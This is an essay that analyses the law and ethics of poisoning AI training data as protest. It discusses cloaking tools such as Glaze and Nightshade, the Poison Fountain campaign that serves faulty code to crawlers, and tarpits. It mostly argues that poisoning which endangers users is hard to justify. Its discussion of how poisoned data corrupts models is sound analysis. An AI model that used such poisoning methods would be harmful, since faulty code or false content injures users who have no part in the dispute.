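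American copyright law protects pictures but not facts, as Siva Kumar and colleagues explained in 2018, so an illustrator has a stronger claim than the owner of a site that lists train times. Whether developers may lawfully train on her pictures without permission is still disputed. In June 2025 one federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, though its collection of pirated copies was not. Two days later, another ruled in favour of Meta but wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because it can flood the market with competing works.

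Developers have little basis for a copyright claim against an artist who poisons her own work, since she is free to alter it. But someone who poisons another person's article or photograph may face a claim from its owner.

An artist might also argue that removing the cloak from her picture is illegal, because American law forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work. But anyone can view and copy a cloaked picture, so a court could easily decide that the cloak does not control access. No court seems to have ruled on this.

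Winning a copyright case would not entitle an artist to damage the developer's model. Neither the American nor the British computer-crime statute makes an exception for people whose work the developer has taken.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act makes the companies that supply high-risk AI systems responsible for protecting them against data poisoning. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, lending, education and policing. They must withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses, and where appropriate, suppliers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks "trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)". The article does not make poisoning a crime, and a supplier's duties are the same whoever poisons the data.

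These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system, but the Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity.

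In 2018 Siva Kumar and colleagues could not say who would be liable if an attack made an AI product injure somebody, partly because the industry had no agreed standard of care. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, a manufacturer whose defective product injures somebody owes the same compensation even if an outsider contributed to the harm. A patient injured by a poisoned medical system could therefore claim against its manufacturer without finding the poisoner.

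Article 15 will protect some systems that people have good reason to resist. For example, the Act classes software that identifies people by their faces from a distance as high-risk wherever it allows such software. Suppliers will therefore have to guard against poisoning by the people their software identifies, including those who cloak photographs of their own faces.

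## Can poisoning be justified as protest?

Breaking the law can be right, so the law does not settle whether poisoning AI systems in protest is justified. Cloaking one's own pictures is fairly easy to defend. Feeding faulty code to every crawler that visits a website is much harder to defend, because it can hurt users who have no part in the dispute, and planting false news is even harder to defend.

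### The argument from civil disobedience

In April 2026 three academics at Monash University argued in The Conversation, a site where researchers write for the public, that data poisoning can be a form of civil disobedience. They compared it to Rosa Parks's refusal to sit at the back of an Alabama bus, which led to a 13-month boycott. They also compared it to sabotage by workers fighting for labour rights, such as hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls and farm workers who broke machinery. They argued that poisoning may be ethical, even where it is illegal, if AI companies damage people's rights to privacy, copyright, secure work or education with the state's approval.

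Most data poisoning is more like salting the sugar than like Parks's protest. Parks acted openly, broke the rule she was protesting against and harmed nobody, whereas someone who salts the sugar acts secretly and spoils a guest's coffee.

The article also uses "poisoning" loosely, to cover jokes on Reddit, false edits to Wikipedia, and Silverer, a tool that lets people alter their photographs before posting them so that they are harder to turn into deepfakes. Monash developed Silverer with the Australian Federal Police, so few people would call using it disobedience. Civil disobedience has to break a law, and an artist who cloaks her own pictures probably does not break one. Her cloaking is better described as legal protest, which needs less justification.

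### Rawls's conditions

The Monash academics quote the American philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience a stabilising device in a constitutional system. But most poisoning would probably not meet his conditions. The extract *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience* defines civil disobedience as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change a law or policy. Rawls had in mind people who accept a broadly just democracy but think it is doing something seriously wrong. They normally try legal methods first. They also give fair notice, accept the legal consequences and appeal to principles that most citizens share.

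Many philosophers find this too strict, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* sets out objections to nearly every condition. Even on looser versions, three common kinds of poisoning fare very differently:

| Test | Cloaking one's own picture | Serving faulty code to every crawler | Planting false news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Possible: she can announce that she uses cloaks | Partial: the campaign is public, the organisers and the errors are hidden | Fails: it works only if somebody believes it |
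| Accepting the consequences | Few legal consequences to accept | Fails if the organisers stay anonymous | Fails if the author stays anonymous |
| Last resort | Plausible if developers ignore opt-outs | Doubtful where blocking crawlers works | Fails: the author could publish true criticism |
| Proportion | Good if the cloak protects only her own style | Poor: anyone may end up running the code | Poor: it misleads the public |
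| Appeal to the public | Possible, through what she says about it | Weak | Fails |

Openness undermines poisoning, because a developer that knows which documents are poisoned can discard them. Some philosophers would accept secrecy if protesters take responsibility afterwards, since anti-nuclear activists who announced a trespass in advance, for example, would be stopped at the gate. Edward Snowden took responsibility after leaking documents about American surveillance. A poisoner could do the same by keeping a list of the poisoned pages and publishing it under her own name after a fixed time, so that developers could leave those pages out of later models.

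Accepting the consequences also helps show that a protester is sincere. *Brownlee Expert Report for R. v. Breen* (2023) argued that a legal excuse based on deep conviction suits non-violent climate activists partly because they are "willing to be seen and to bear the risks". An anonymous poisoner may be just as sincere but gives the public less reason to believe it. Poisoners may have understandable reasons for hiding, such as the threat of a long prison sentence, and some philosophers think it unreasonable to expect protesters to accept one.

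Artists can fairly claim to have tried other methods. They have complained publicly, sued, and asked crawlers to stay away. But legal methods have not failed completely, since a group of authors won a settlement from Anthropic. Website owners can also refuse access. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that more than 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in the C4 dataset became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. An owner has a much better case for poisoning if crawlers ignore such restrictions.

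Rawls also thought civil disobedience was best suited to clear violations of basic liberties, such as denying a minority the vote. He preferred to leave most economic disputes to ordinary politics because reasonable people disagree about them and find it hard to set aside their own interests. The artists' complaint about payment for training data looks like one of these disputes. Their complaint about lack of consent is a better basis for an appeal to the public, since it could matter to anyone who has posted a photograph. Rawls's critics would allow protest on a wider range of issues, and many would allow it against private companies.

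Poisoning is also difficult to justify as a public appeal. People can see a sit-in, but usually only a crawler reads a page of faulty code, so the poisoner has to explain the protest somewhere else. Rawls also wrote that civil disobedience "may warn and admonish" but "is not itself a threat", whereas Nightshade's makers offer their tool as a deterrent. Other accounts of civil disobedience allow more pressure. Martin Luther King came to think that appeals to conscience needed "some form of constructive coercive power" behind them. He aimed to force a negotiation, so this defence suits a poisoner whose demand the developer could meet.

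Planting false news cannot be justified as protest on any of these accounts, because it deceives the public whose sense of justice the protester is supposed to address. A joke posted in a satire forum is more innocent, at least if nobody republishes it as news.

### Sabotage and self-defence

An act can fail all these tests and still be right. Rawls thought militant resistance was sometimes justified, but left it outside his theory. In *Civil and Uncivil Disobedience*, Delmas (2026) uses "uncivil disobedience" for principled lawbreaking that is secret, destructive, evasive or offensive, and argues that some of it can be justified, case by case.

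"Sabotage" describes Poison Fountain more accurately than "civil disobedience" does, since the project's stated aim is to cause damage. One of Delmas's examples is close to data poisoning. In 1983 the environmental group Earth First! drove metal stakes into trees in Oregon that the government planned to sell for timber. The stakes did not kill the trees, but they could wreck a saw and injure the person using it. The activists therefore gave notice and marked some of the trees with yellow ribbons.

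A logging company that heeded the warning would leave the trees standing, which was what the activists wanted. Someone who wants crawlers to leave her website alone can likewise announce that it contains poisoned pages. If developers stay away, she gets what she wanted and no user encounters the poison. Poison Fountain would defeat its purpose by giving such a warning about each page, because it works only if developers take the material.

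Defenders of sabotage have often said that it harms only the employer. Delmas quotes the French anarchist Émile Pouget, who wrote in the early twentieth century that workers' sabotage "hits capital only in the bank account". This was not always true of sabotage in factories, and it is even less true of sabotaging a model that millions of people use.

Secrecy doesn't always make sabotage wrong. *Resistance in the data-driven society* mentions enslaved Africans in America who damaged their tools and pretended to be ill. They could have been killed for refusing openly. Most website owners who object to AI crawlers face no comparable danger, so they need another reason for hiding what they do.

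In *Strategies for resistance, right now*, Burns (2025) summarises six strategies from the same paper and lists self-defence against data exploitation separately from subversion, which includes sabotage. This distinction helps in assessing cloaking. Self-defence normally has to be necessary, proportionate and aimed at whoever is responsible for the threat. Glaze fits these conditions well because it interferes with a model's ability to copy one artist and does little to anyone else. Nightshade fits less well because, if it works, people who have never heard of the artist ask for a dog and get a cat. That damage is hard to justify unless Nightshade works as a deterrent.

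### Should people be able to resist AI?

*Technologies of Resistance to AI* (Agnew, McKee and colleagues, 2023), written by eight researchers at Google DeepMind, makes a broader defence of resistance. It argues that designers should make AI open to resistance by the people it affects. The researchers doubt that any single set of values could suit everybody. They also point out that audits and industry standards help only if the company responsible acts on them, and that new laws take time. Someone harmed by a system may not get the company's cooperation or be able to wait for a new law.

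Agnew and colleagues compare possible remedies by whose consent each needs, what skills or resources it takes, how quickly it works and what it risks. Data leverage, which includes poisoning, does well on consent because the people harmed can use it without asking the developer. It does worse on risk, mainly because people who use it publicly may face retaliation. Agnew and colleagues discuss the Luddites, English textile workers who broke looms in the early nineteenth century. The Luddites objected to machines that lowered wages and produced worse cloth, rather than to all machinery, and the government executed 60 to 70 of them.

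This argument supports only some kinds of poisoning. The researchers care less about making models useless than about letting people change a model and still benefit from it, such as a transgender person who wants to remove a former name from a dataset. Poisoning that tries to make a model worse at everything doesn't give people this kind of control. The researchers also want designers to build in ways to resist, and people would have less reason to poison data if developers did so.

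### Harm to users

The Monash academics themselves raise the most obvious objection, which is that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harm it is meant to resist. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) likewise warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage". A patient who follows harmful advice from a model like the one Alber and colleagues poisoned may have no connection with the dispute over training data. Faulty code from a poisoned model can hurt people who never use AI, for example if a pharmacy's new ordering software loses their prescriptions.

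No one seems to have documented such an injury from protest poisoning, which is unsurprising because no one has shown that it changed a model. But anyone who poisons data in the hope of changing a model has to consider how that change could affect people.

Defenders of poisoning can reply that strikes also hurt outsiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that a legal strike by ambulance workers may do more harm than minor vandalism. This is a good reply to the claim that protest must never inconvenience the public. However, people using a poisoned model get no warning, whereas ambulance workers can announce a strike and keep an emergency service running, and patients can look for another way to get to hospital.

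Another reply is that poisoning teaches people not to trust AI, but this works only for mistakes that people notice. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026), an essay in Polish, begins with a cat that, according to Google's AI summaries, wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. A reader who sees that answer may well become more careful, and nobody gets hurt. But when poisoning leads an AI to write faulty code that looks correct, users learn nothing from the mistake until the code fails.

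Defenders may also blame the developer for copying the material without permission and not checking it. The developer does share responsibility, especially if it sells the model for medical use, but the poisoner put the error there on purpose and could foresee that a stranger might rely on it.

### Small developers and the shared web

Poisoning may also do the most damage to the developers with the least power. The public filters available to small teams let through nearly all of Poison Fountain's code, while the largest companies can afford to build better ones. A university or volunteer group might therefore end up with a worse model while the companies that angered the protesters carried on much as before, and those companies' customers would have one less alternative.

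Being small does not give a developer a right to other people's work, and open models have caused some of the harm that artists complain about. The Reddit user who copied Hollie Mengert's style started from an open model. That gives her a good reason to cloak her pictures, but it is a much weaker reason to serve faulty code to a research crawler that would have obeyed a request to stay away. A website owner can reduce the unfairness by asking crawlers to stay out and serving poison only to those that ignore the request.

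Some methods also damage resources that everybody uses. False edits to Wikipedia, for example, waste the time of volunteers who had no say in how companies use their work. Doctored public datasets can mislead scientists, and *Distributed Denial of Science* does not advocate this kind of poisoning "under any circumstances".

Defenders of poisoning could answer that AI companies have already filled the web with machine-written junk, and that a tarpit, a maze of pages visible only to crawlers, adds little to what human readers see. This is mostly right about tarpits, even if their pages still clutter archives that researchers use, but it does not excuse vandalising an encyclopedia.

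### Techniques that others can copy

A tool that lets an artist mislead a model may also help a propagandist. Agnew and colleagues reply that powerful groups already have money, laws and police, so new ways of resisting mostly help people who lack them. They add that these techniques usually require control over the data, which limits their use to the people the data comes from.

The reply works well for cloaking, since a government gains little from disguising an illustrator's drawings. But it works badly for poisoning through the open web, where anyone can publish and a government can publish far more than an artist. The Pravda network produces millions of articles a year. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) discusses data corruption as a military strategy that could also affect civilians' data.

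Protesters can fairly say that states did not need them to discover data poisoning, since security researchers published most of the methods and marketers sell some of them as a service. But a protest campaign might give a hostile government a convenient tool, or a crowd of poisoners to hide among. How much it helps depends on the campaign. A public tool that generates convincing errors is more useful to a propagandist than a program that people use to cloak their own pictures.

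Agnew and colleagues also accept that people will sometimes resist beneficial uses of AI. They call this "a feature, not a bug", because a system that anyone can resist needs the consent of many people. But poisoning can also override consent if one person with a website can damage a model that millions of others are happy to use.

### The chance that it does nothing

Wilkowski doubts that these methods count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or the flood of AI-generated material. Cloaks help only artists who know about and use them, and companies can adapt. Prompt attacks usually affect one user at a time until the company fixes the flaw. He argues that none of this makes AI tools less useful in general, and that their growing usefulness is what threatens creative workers. An effective attack would have to work everywhere and make AI useless for at least some important purposes.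 He thinks attacks on training data come closer to this, because developers have less control over so much text.

His test of effectiveness conflicts with the test of proportion, so a poisoner who wants to satisfy Wilkowski will find it harder to satisfy Rawls. A cloak that protects one illustrator doesn't change the industry, while an attack that ruined AI for important purposes would hurt everyone who relied on it for those purposes.

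Resistance can be worthwhile without changing an industry, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that protesters who hug trees protect the forest for a while even if they only delay the loggers. Similarly, a cloak that deters one careless copier helps its owner. Others may value the act as a refusal to cooperate. These are good reasons for low-effort, harmless acts, but not for putting strangers at risk. A group seeking publicity could plant something harmless and obvious, such as an odd phrase that a model repeats.

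Critics can consistently call poisoning both dangerous and useless as protest, because one bad program could hurt the person who runs it, while a developer would probably need to see much wider damage before it changed its policy.

### Lack of consent

Protesters give two main reasons for poisoning, and they justify different things. The first, given by many artists, is that developers used their work without asking. Communications of the ACM describes how Ben Zhao, one of the researchers behind Glaze and Nightshade, spoke to an artist whose style anyone could now request from an image generator. He asked whether she would use a tool to disrupt this, and her answer was "a resounding yes".

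Her objection supports altering her own pictures and aiming the effect at people who take them without permission. It doesn't depend on a court agreeing that training on them is illegal, because people can reasonably object to things the law allows. But she has no such claim over other people's work, and her reason for cloaking a picture ends if a developer gets her permission or agrees to leave the picture alone. The objection also gives her no complaint against a model trained only on material whose owners agreed.

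Lack of consent could also justify showing crawlers a decoy in place of a website's real pages. But it does not explain why the decoy should contain dangerous errors, since harmless text would protect the real pages equally well. *Hijacking Text Heritage* defends poisoning as a response to unfair control over data, but it rejects campaigns that shame people for using language models and stresses that any resistance should be non-violent.

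### The danger from advanced AI

Poison Fountain gives the other reason, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. According to Landymore, its website cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton in support of this claim. Consent and payment would not address this concern, because a dangerous model would be just as dangerous if its developer had licensed all its training data. If the threat is real, preventing it could justify much more disruption than a copyright dispute could. It might also excuse protesters from trying every legal method first. Rawls himself allowed that they may have no duty to do so in extreme cases.

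Poison Fountain's method suits its stated purpose badly. Its natural targets are the few companies building the most capable systems, since neither a small open model nor an image generator that copies illustrators is an obvious threat to humanity. Yet poison served to every crawler may affect small developers most, for the reasons above.

The poison would also have to reduce the danger, which it might do by making progress slower or more expensive. But a model that has learned scattered programming errors could still be very capable, and it might make those errors while writing the software meant to keep it under control. Before putting users at risk, a campaigner would need some reason to think that the poison weakens a model's dangerous abilities more than the safeguards.

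Philosophers had a similar debate about nuclear weapons. Ronald Dworkin thought civil disobedience against them was unjustified because it rested on a judgement about policy rather than a principle such as equal rights. Robert Goodin replied that the line between policy and principle was arbitrary, and that protesters should be free to pursue the common good. Goodin's view seems more reasonable when survival may be at stake, but it does not settle which methods are acceptable. A large enough threat can seem to excuse almost anything, and Landymore notes that some people already call for blowing up data centres. Someone who poisons data to protect humanity therefore needs evidence that it will help and that a less harmful method would not work as well.
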